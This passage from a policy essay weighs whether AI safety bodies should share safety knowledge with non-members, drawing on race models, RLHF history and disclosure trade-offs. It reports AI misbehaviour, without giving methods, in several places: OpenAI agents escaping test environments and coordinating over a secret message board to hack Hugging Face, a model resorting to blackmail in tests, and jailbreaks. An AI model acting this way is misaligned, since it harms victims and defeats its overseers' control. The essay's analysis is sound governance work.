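Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents but not to cooperate on technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A quick message could stop the other government from treating it as an act of war. Ding's theory is encouraging here, because such a message needs much less trust than joint engineering.

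Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in China and technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could use the channel to share incident reports, they would have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

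By November Bessent was describing a wider exchange. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the incident channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Those could be general procedures, which both RAND and Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly safe to discuss. If they include the actual tests for cyber or biological capabilities, the exchange would fall in the area that Bucknall and colleagues found harder, and it would be worth much more to a developer that has no such tests.

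Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington had tightened its technology restrictions days before the summit. It isn't clear whether the round of talks due in November took place.

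Such contacts can weaken, as they have in nuclear security. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation in the field, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear threats. In July 2026 experts from both countries met at the centre for two days of unofficial talks.

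## When sharing safety knowledge raises risk

American officials withheld nuclear locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that, with the locks, Pakistan would keep its weapons readier to fire. Sharing AI safety knowledge could also raise risk by helping a developer build stronger models, encouraging the developer to take bigger risks, or showing attackers which weaknesses to target.

If sharing safety knowledge adds more risk than it removes, withholding it lowers total risk even when it recruits nobody, as in the ten-developer model. But the danger can come from members as well as outsiders, so each reason for secrecy raises the question of who shouldn't have the knowledge.

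### Methods that also build capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known safety method to have become a commercial asset. People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want was to have people judge its actions, then train it towards the ones they approved of. He expected simple versions to have problems, partly because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action, and he wanted researchers to work on fixes. But most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human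 judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it could be done in practice.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned out to be practical enough for commercial products. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had about 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

Christiano still thought the early work had been worthwhile. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable, and that avoiding it might have slowed progress for a while but led to a more abrupt jump later. He guessed, in what he called a "wild" estimate, that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

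A commenter replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought the free, easy-to-use chat window mattered more, as did the fact that the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

The closest thing to a test was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had gone through the full procedure, in which a second model predicts human ratings, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. However, OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the comparison probably understates how much the ratings contributed.

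The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method, and the commenter considered the result commercially unviable. If both are right, Christiano was wrong to think that imitation was nearly as good. But Sydney was hard to sell because it behaved badly, so withholding RLHF also carries a risk. A developer without the method may release a worse chatbot instead of none.

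Christiano and the commenter ended up fairly close on the size of the effect. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2–5% of total investment in AI, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter thought this money sped up AI progress three to five times as much as other AI spending. They didn't settle how soon someone else would have developed RLHF, which matters most for secrecy. If rivals would find a method within a year, withholding it delays them by less than a year and leaves them with worse-behaved models in the meantime.

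A members-only rule doesn't address this danger well. The Frontier Model Forum's members include several of the developers closest to the frontier, so sharing a dual-use method among them speeds up the companies that are already ahead. If the method is too dangerous for a small company outside the forum, it's hard to see why Google and OpenAI should have it, so the argument supports the inventor telling nobody.

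In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues give a reason for sharing safety knowledge with some developers but not others. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system, so publishing to everyone favours the least cautious. Keeping those groups behind also gives careful leading developers more time for safety work. They acknowledge that this depends on the leading developers being fairly responsible. A body that followed this advice would choose recipients by how careful they are, so it would sometimes have to refuse a member and help a nonmember.

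There is also a case for publishing capability research to everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories take 18 months when they race and 69 months when they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead by going faster, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

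Gan says real publication falls short of this because companies release findings late and keep some private, and because foreign rivals also read what they publish. The result is also about full openness, whereas six members sharing methods only with each other would have less reason to race among themselves but could still race against everyone outside.

### Seat belts and racing cars

In 1966 the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that without such devices, annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher. The economist Sam Peltzman couldn't find this benefit in the accident figures. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

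Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to added protection by taking more risks, as when a driver in a safer car goes faster. The effect on pedestrians matters most for AI, because they bear some of the added danger while the driver gets both the protection and the faster trip.

Peltzman's numbers haven't held up well. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect.

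*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used American data from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. If belts had made people drive much more dangerously, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen. They did not rise in most of the analyses, but did in a few.

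Racing drivers seem to behave differently. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

A plausible explanation is that reckless driving saves a commuter only a few minutes but may win a racing driver the race. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses an AI laboratory as its main example, makes this point about American stock-car racing. People compensate most when they still have a lot to gain from taking more risk. In commercial flying, early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes, because hardly anyone would have flown in aeroplanes that crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

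AI developers look more like racing drivers than commuters, since a slightly more capable model can win a lot of customers.

### What the race models imply

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems that companies release are just as risky as before. The app, which GovAI published in December 2022, implements a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe that shows how this could happen.

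In the model, each company trades off safety against performance. If there is no disaster, a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system and so a better chance against its rivals. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but it also lets companies push performance further for the same risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of capability adds 2 percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a company stops at five units, where the total risk is 10%. Then a new method halves the risk per unit. The total risk falls to 5% if the company stays at five units, but it returns to 10% if competition pushes the company to ten units, and rises to 12% at twelve. In general, a method that halves the risk per unit lowers total risk only if capability less than doubles.

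The company may not be able to get that far, though. If six units is the most that anyone can build at a reasonable cost, its risk falls to 6% even if it doesn't care about safety. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit the performance boundary. A reckless company is already at the boundary, so any safety improvement lowers its risk, but a somewhat careful company has stayed below it and may respond to a small improvement by going faster.

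Risk compensation is a weak argument against helping careless outsiders, because they have the least room to become less careful, though the help only works if they use the method. In the model, total risk can also rise after a breakthrough, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a related model with explicit formulas. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

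p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, and B and A measure how productive that computing power is. The exponents β and α determine how fast performance and safety grow with computing power, while θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), and a disaster harms every developer, including the winner.

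Jensen and colleagues looked for spending levels at which no developer would want to change only its own spending. With identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ > α/β. Multiplying spending on both safety and performance by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ), so when θβ is larger than α, the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety spending increases it.

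For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and each developer starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Each then uses four times as much computing power for both safety and performance. The chance falls to about 7% if θ is 0.5 but rises to about 18% if θ is 2.

Jensen and colleagues describe these claims as robust observations, not mathematical proofs, because they found them by solving the model for many sets of numbers. The claims are also about computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* likewise reports that giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

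A pure safety discovery is better represented by a higher A. Jensen and colleagues don't report that case, but it can be calculated from their equations. Suppose two identical developers have α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1, and a disaster would harm each of them half as much as winning would benefit them. If each starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, doubling A lowers that chance to about 7%. It would have fallen to about 5% if they hadn't moved some spending from safety to performance. In this example, competition cancels about a third of the benefit.

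In Gan's model, safety work also helps, but less than slowing down. If every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. A shared limit on research lowers it to about 4%. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario and isn't an estimate of the real risk.

Safety knowledge probably helps less because of risk compensation, but that is a weak reason to withhold it. In most of these examples, the world is safer with the knowledge, or at least no worse off.

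The concern that developers will use safety gains to move faster could still justify treating members differently if membership limited how much risk they took. A member barred from releasing models above a certain level of risk couldn't use all its safety gains to move faster, as a nonmember could. This argument comes closest of those here to supporting exclusion as such, but it requires a body that sets real limits on its members' risk. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't restrict how fast anyone develops AI. Under rules like that, members can trade safety gains for speed as freely as nonmembers.

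Helping only members could also put pressure on nonmembers. In Jensen and colleagues' model, giving cheaper computing power to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the world less safe, partly because the rivals take less care in order to keep up. Although a safety method doesn't make computing power cheaper, it would put much the same pressure on nonmembers if it saved members money that they then spent on performance.

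### Weaknesses that attackers can use

An attacker may need only a description of a flaw, while the developer may need weeks to build and test a repair, so publishing the details immediately tends to help attackers first. Wasil and colleagues add that disclosure is irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds the details can still publish them later. That is a reason to wait when in doubt. But waiting can also do irreversible harm if another developer releases an open-weight model with the same flaw in the meantime.

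How long to wait depends mostly on whether anyone can fix the flaw. If the model runs on its developer's own servers, one repair protects every user. The finder can tell the developer, wait for the repair and then publish, when the details are of little use against that model. If the flaw also affects other companies' models, the finder has to give those companies time to make repairs too. A body that tells only its members must then either publish and expose the nonmembers, or keep the details secret and deny outside researchers the chance to learn from them.

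An open-weight developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so publishing the details of a flaw after two months may do almost as much harm as publishing them on the first day. The danger shrinks only as people move to newer models or put other protections around the old one. Whoever finds the flaw should therefore tell the developer even sooner, in case it is about to release another model with the same flaw, and keep the working details private for much longer.

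A flaw won't stay secret forever. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding it themselves. Over a four-week wait for a repair, the chance that they find it is about 8%, a risk probably worth accepting. Over a year, it is about 65%. If the flaw can't be fixed, attackers will probably know about it by then, and keeping quiet may do more to leave victims unprepared than to prevent attacks.

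Whether to warn users also depends on who the flaw could harm. If strangers can use it to hijack an agent, the business running the agent can block the agent's access to incoming email or switch to another model. The business needs to know that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but not how to exploit it. When a flaw lets users get help with a weapon, however, the person running the model may be the attacker, so warning every user could do more harm than good. A private warning to other developers would be more useful, because they can check their own models before releasing them.

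Membership has little to do with who should receive the working details of a flaw. A nonmember whose models have the flaw needs them urgently, while a member whose models don't have it may have little need for them. The details should be withheld from attackers and from anyone who can't keep them secret or has no defensive use for them. Some outside researchers should receive them because they can find mistakes in a repair that the developer missed.

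### How the reasons apply to the five kinds of knowledge

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical cases, and an unusual report or method could fall elsewhere.

| Kind of safety knowledge | Builds capability | Encourages risk-taking | Helps attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General methods | Weak to strong, depending on the method | Moderate | Weak |
| Reports of failures and near misses | Weak | Very weak | Moderate until the gap is closed |
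| Specific weaknesses in safeguards | Weak | Weak | Strong until repaired, and for longer in released weights |
| Test sets and hazardous material | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if the material is dangerous |
| Tacit know-how | Moderate to strong | Moderate | Weak |

General methods vary the most in how much they improve a model's capabilities. A tool that detects harmful content does little to make a model more capable, while a training method like RLHF can turn a model into a much better product. A body would have to judge each method separately. If it decided that a method was too useful for building powerful AI, it should also worry about its own members using it.

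The case for secrecy is weakest for failure reports. A rival who reads about an agent that escaped its test environment learns little about building a better agent, and is more likely to become careful than reckless. The report may help attackers if it describes an unfixed vulnerability in detail, but its author can omit those details or send them only to developers with the same vulnerability.

Tacit know-how is harder to share selectively, because engineers who teach it may reveal a lot about their own models. Members need to be careful even with each other, because they compete. But attackers would struggle to gain much from know-how that takes months of working together to learn.

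Test sets raise all three problems. They can contain dangerous information, serve as training material for attacks, and give a developer false confidence if it treats a good score as permission to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Before receiving a test set, both members and nonmembers should have to show that they have a model to test and somewhere secure to keep the material.

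## How far AI safety knowledge can be kept exclusive

A members-only test set stops being a reason to join once nonmembers can get something similar elsewhere. In the ten-developer example, leakage protected outsiders but also weakened their reason to join. A body that wants to withhold knowledge from nonmembers therefore needs to know how much of it leaks, how fast, and to whom.

Companies publish some of what they know, employees carry some of it to their next job, and outsiders work some of it out for themselves.

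### What the laboratories publish

Most published safety research doesn't come from the Frontier Model Forum's members. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and classed 2,328 as AI safety. Nine of those were from 2019 and 999 were from 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Google DeepMind's researchers appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, together about a tenth of them.

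The count understates the companies' share because it leaves out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears. Even if all three companies stopped publishing, though, a nonmember would still have plenty of safety work to read.

It would find much more on some subjects than on others. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only 53 on monitoring and three on biological risk. The Forum's members have their own test sets for biological risk.

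Counting publications can't show how much a company holds back, because the count leaves out unpublished findings. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) sorted 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but the fall may only mean that Anthropic had started writing more about its products, as the author acknowledges.

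The evidence on withholding comes mostly from people who have worked at AI companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of the article. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad.

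DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says it did so to avoid seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company did publish security flaws, after giving the affected firm time to fix them.

DeepMind's six-month embargo seems to have been aimed mainly at capabilities research. One researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind now releasing the 2017 transformer paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) worried about losing access to work like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The reporting shows that a large laboratory can keep research to itself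 for six months, but not how often it does so with safety research.

Even a short delay in publishing safety information matters if the model is already out. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by publishing its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, argues that the leading companies keep some safety research internal. Its author is confident of this but much less sure why they do it. The essay rests partly on anecdote, including conversations with unnamed employees, and the author calls it speculative in places.

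The essay contains conflicting accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of it goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, while Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing such work. French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems like hate speech and self-harm. A researcher at Anthropic said staff there were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

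That effort probably explains why much safety work goes unpublished. The essay attributes most of these cases to innocent causes such as lack of time, but it also suggests commercial motives, which it calls "safety hoarding". A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or might hide an expensive safeguard to avoid being asked why it doesn't use it.

A commenter on the essay doubted that customers would reward a company for reducing catastrophic risk. A business will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay for a lower chance of a global disaster, because it faces that risk whichever company it buys from. If that's right, companies have the least commercial reason to withhold knowledge about preventing catastrophes, which is the safety knowledge that matters most to everyone else.

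Bad publicity is a more convincing reason for secrecy. Another commenter pointed out that many news articles vilified Anthropic after it published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. Such coverage may make a company hesitate to publish similar results.

Some knowledge never gets into papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classed 383 of 2,157 generative AI papers from five large companies as safety and reliability research. It also listed information that only the companies can see, including records of how people use their models, internal incident reports, the data used to shape a model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Publishing more papers wouldn't release most of this information, and disclosing it could expose a company to lawsuits.

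### Tools that anyone can use

A small company that reads a paper about a safety method still has to write the software, but some Forum members have given software away too. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and updated it in January 2026. Petri uses one model to pose as users and other systems and provoke bad behaviour from a second model, while a third scores the results. Also in October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that classify content using any written policy the user supplies.

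A developer in Paris or Hangzhou could download these tools as soon as they were released, but would still need computing power to run them and someone to interpret the results. Neither tool replaces a set of expert-written biology questions, so the members have mostly shared general tools and kept the hazardous test material. That seems sensible, but it leaves a safety body with less to offer a company that mainly wants software.

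### The Hugging Face reports

The disclosure of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case of a member telling everyone about a serious failure. OpenAI published its first notice, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, on 21 July. Hugging Face had published its own technical account by 29 July, according to Fortune (2026).

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI described a secret message board that its agents had used to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, released a 91-page analysis the same day.

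Within about six weeks of the attack, any developer in the world could read a detailed account of it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also lists the company's planned fixes, including tighter network controls, regular automated security tests and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. A nonmember can check its own test environments against that list.

A warning in June would have been more useful. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. No sharing rule would have helped much at that stage, because OpenAI couldn't pass on warnings it hadn't recognised.

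OpenAI's openness about the attack may also be unusual. The victim was another company, which published its own account, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack secret for long. If an agent escapes its test environment but never leaves the developer's own network, outsiders may never find out. Even in this case, outsiders depend on OpenAI for much of what they know, since it asked METR and Redwood to study only the events of 7 to 13 July.

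### Employees who change jobs

OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their rivals are based in California, where most agreements not to work for a competitor have been void since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread what they knew.

Trade-secret law bars departing employees from taking files or revealing specific secrets, but not from using their general skill and experience. An investigator who has learned which oddities in an AI agent's logs matter can use that judgement at the next company, as long as they don't take the logs.

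AI companies have gone to court over employee departures. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. Neither lawsuit was about a safety method. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI, partly because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI, as opposed to xAI's former employees, had done.

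Many staff move between the leading laboratories, and the flow is uneven. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. In June 2026, Fortune reported that departures had raised doubts about whether DeepMind could win the AI race.

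Safety researchers who change employers can bring years of unwritten experience to a rival within weeks. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024. People also share knowledge without changing jobs. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs "diffuse around informally".

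This works less well outside California. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its UK staff to noncompete agreements of up to a year. The essay also says that informal talk is unlikely to reach laboratories in China.

Some researchers do move from Western labs to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in 2025, and in December that year Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. Their moves show that expertise can reach China, but they are weak evidence about safety expertise, because both men are known for building capable models. For a small open-weight developer, salaries are a bigger obstacle than distance, because it can't match what these people earn.

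### Working it out from the outside

Trade-secret law also lets a company use anything it discovers for itself or learns by studying a product it obtained lawfully. How long discovery takes depends a great deal on the information.

People can find weaknesses in safeguards within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and within about a week the US government had told the company about a possible jailbreak. Sherwood News cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had used particular prompts to get past some of the model's restrictions. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said the technique might also affect other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Amazon's researchers could find such a flaw that quickly, so could other people, and some of them wouldn't report it.

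Methods take longer to spread, but how much longer is hard to measure. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic idea of RLHF together in 2017, and two of them later helped found Anthropic. In January 2022, OpenAI described the version that led to ChatGPT. Anthropic published its own version in April and DeepMind in September. The short gaps reflect the earlier publication and staff movement as well as independent work.

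A company can also train its model on a rival's answers. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style much better than its knowledge. The models also became less toxic, so they had learned some of ChatGPT's good behaviour along with its style.

But a model's answers reveal little about how its developer produced them. A rival can see that Claude refused a question without knowing whether the refusal came from training or from a separate filter, or how many harmless questions such a filter blocks by mistake. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It warned that models built this way might lack its safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning makes sense,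 because collecting a model's answers doesn't copy a filter that runs outside the model.

Even when someone is likely to discover a withheld method independently, a particular outsider may still go without it. Suppose ten other developers each have a 10% chance of working out the method within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, so the method probably won't stay unique to its inventor. But each developer still has a 90% chance of not finding it, and any that find it may not share it.

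### Why self-driving car companies keep their crash data

Self-driving car companies illustrate how much safety knowledge firms can keep to themselves. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people, each from a different organisation, who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. All of them saw benefits in sharing data, and one complained about the number of autonomous cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to "collect the same data over and over". Yet most were unwilling to make their own crash data public, and none reported using anyone else's to design cars.

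The interviewees were more worried about what competitors could learn from shared crash data than about privacy. Most of the companies already blurred people's faces, and the interviewees thought other privacy problems were solvable too. However, crash data can also show what a company considers dangerous, how it designs its sensors and software, and where its cars tend to fail. It can also raise awkward questions about who is legally responsible.

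The data is also expensive to prepare. Companies have to find the few dangerous moments in a huge amount of ordinary driving and label them. One company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. After spending that much, the companies saw the results as their own property, even though the interviewees agreed that road safety is a public good. Sharing was contentious even between teams in the same company.

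The researchers held twelve interviews in 2023 with people they found through personal contacts, all at Western companies. People who agree to such an interview may be more open than their colleagues, so the industry could be even more secretive than the interviews suggest. The interviews can help explain why companies keep safety knowledge to themselves, but they can't show how often this happens.

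Like crash data, logs from a misbehaving AI agent can reveal a company's tools and defences, and finding the lines that matter takes skill. But the lesson from an incident can be much shorter than its records. One interviewee said his team looked for a person lying on the ground, a sign that a car might have hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor could use that tip without seeing the video.

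Sandhaus and colleagues recommend rules that separate knowledge essential for safety, which companies should share, from design details they can keep private. One interviewee's company was working on a different approach, in which several firms improve a shared model using their own data without handing the data over.

AI companies may have less reason to hoard safety knowledge than self-driving car companies do. A self-driving car company has to show its cars are safe before putting them on the road, so it competes heavily on safety. AI companies can sell a model without passing a comparable test. If customers or regulators start to demand more proof of safety, AI companies could have more reason to hoard what they know.

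### How long each kind stays exclusive

The times below are rough judgements from these examples.

| Kind of safety knowledge | How long members could keep it exclusive | How it usually gets out |
|---|---|---|
| General methods | Not at all once published; otherwise months to a few years | Papers, free tools, staff moves |
| Failures with outside victims | Days for the basic facts, weeks for the details | Public reports by the victim or developer |
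| Internal near misses | Possibly years | Staff moves, voluntary reports |
| Specific weaknesses in safeguards | Days to weeks in a popular model | Independent discovery |
| Test sets and hazardous material | Years, if few people have access | Leaks, theft |
| Tacit know-how | Years | Staff moves |

Members are most reluctant to contribute the knowledge they could keep exclusive for longest. A company that hesitates to show its incident logs to its own staff is unlikely to put them in a database that five competitors can read. Test sets are an exception, since the Forum's members have already built some together.

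Jailbreaks are hard to keep exclusive. Members readily share them with one another, but someone else will often find the same flaw before an outside company has had time to decide whether to join. Withholding a jailbreak from nonmembers therefore does little to persuade them to join, and it leaves them exposed during the weeks when a warning would help them most.

### Who gets it first

Leaked safety knowledge may mostly benefit companies that already know a lot, so leaks may limit the harm from exclusion less than they seem to. People with safety experience mostly move between a few rich laboratories, many of them in one part of California, and informal talk probably spreads knowledge among the same laboratories. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits this pattern, since it withstood published hijacking attacks better than new ones.

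A published paper or free tool is available in Beijing and San Francisco on the same day, although a company with more staff can use it sooner.

Being well connected doesn't guarantee safety, either. xAI is in California and recruits from the same pool of engineers as its rivals, yet it fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's latest ranking, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Lack of access to safety knowledge doesn't seem to be its main problem.

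When knowledge is unpublished or hard to write down, it seems to leak fastest to well-connected companies. This weakens the case for exclusion, because a large rival that can hire a member's engineers has less reason to join, while a small developer that can't hire them goes without the knowledge.

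## What AI industry bodies share today, and rules between secrecy and publication

When unpublished safety knowledge doesn't leak to small developers, they can get it only if someone shares it with them. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to do this because its six members already exchange such knowledge under an agreement they signed in March 2025.

### What the Forum's members share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

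- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data).
- Threats, meaning information about who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

Sharing is voluntary, restricted to members, and meant for major risks to public safety and national security. The Forum spent about a year working out this narrow scope with its members' experts and lawyers.

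Specific weaknesses in safeguards fit the agreement well, and members have used the agreement to build test sets. It doesn't list general methods, nor does it list failures and near misses as their own category. An agent's escape from its test environment might count as a capability of concern, but a company could report the escape without mentioning its own mistake in setting up the test.

The Forum also says it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it distinguishes a continuing exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a government, and warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. WANO's chief executives, who worried about frankness, would probably agree. But governments are then the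 main recipients of formal failure reports, and other developers learn from those reports only if a government or the company shares the lessons.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to benefit "the entire AI ecosystem", partly through a public library of solutions. But membership was limited to organizations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute to joint projects, according to the Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The Forum itself defines what counts as a frontier model. xAI, Mistral, Cohere and all the Chinese developers are not members.

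In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced a pilot that would share information with some companies that aren't members. It didn't name the companies, give a date or explain what recipients would have to do in return. Starting with other frontier companies makes sense if the most capable models are the most dangerous, but it means small open-weight developers would come last.

The Forum's plan to share tools too sensitive to publish would be a form of graded disclosure, in which different audiences get different parts of the information, or the same parts at different times.

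### The same channel, used against copying

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that collected their models' answers to train rival models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

This has a safety rationale, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies are also protecting their income, and a small nonmember gains little safety from knowing which accounts have been copying Claude. Such information is therefore a good thing for a body to reserve for members, by the test of the ten-developer model.

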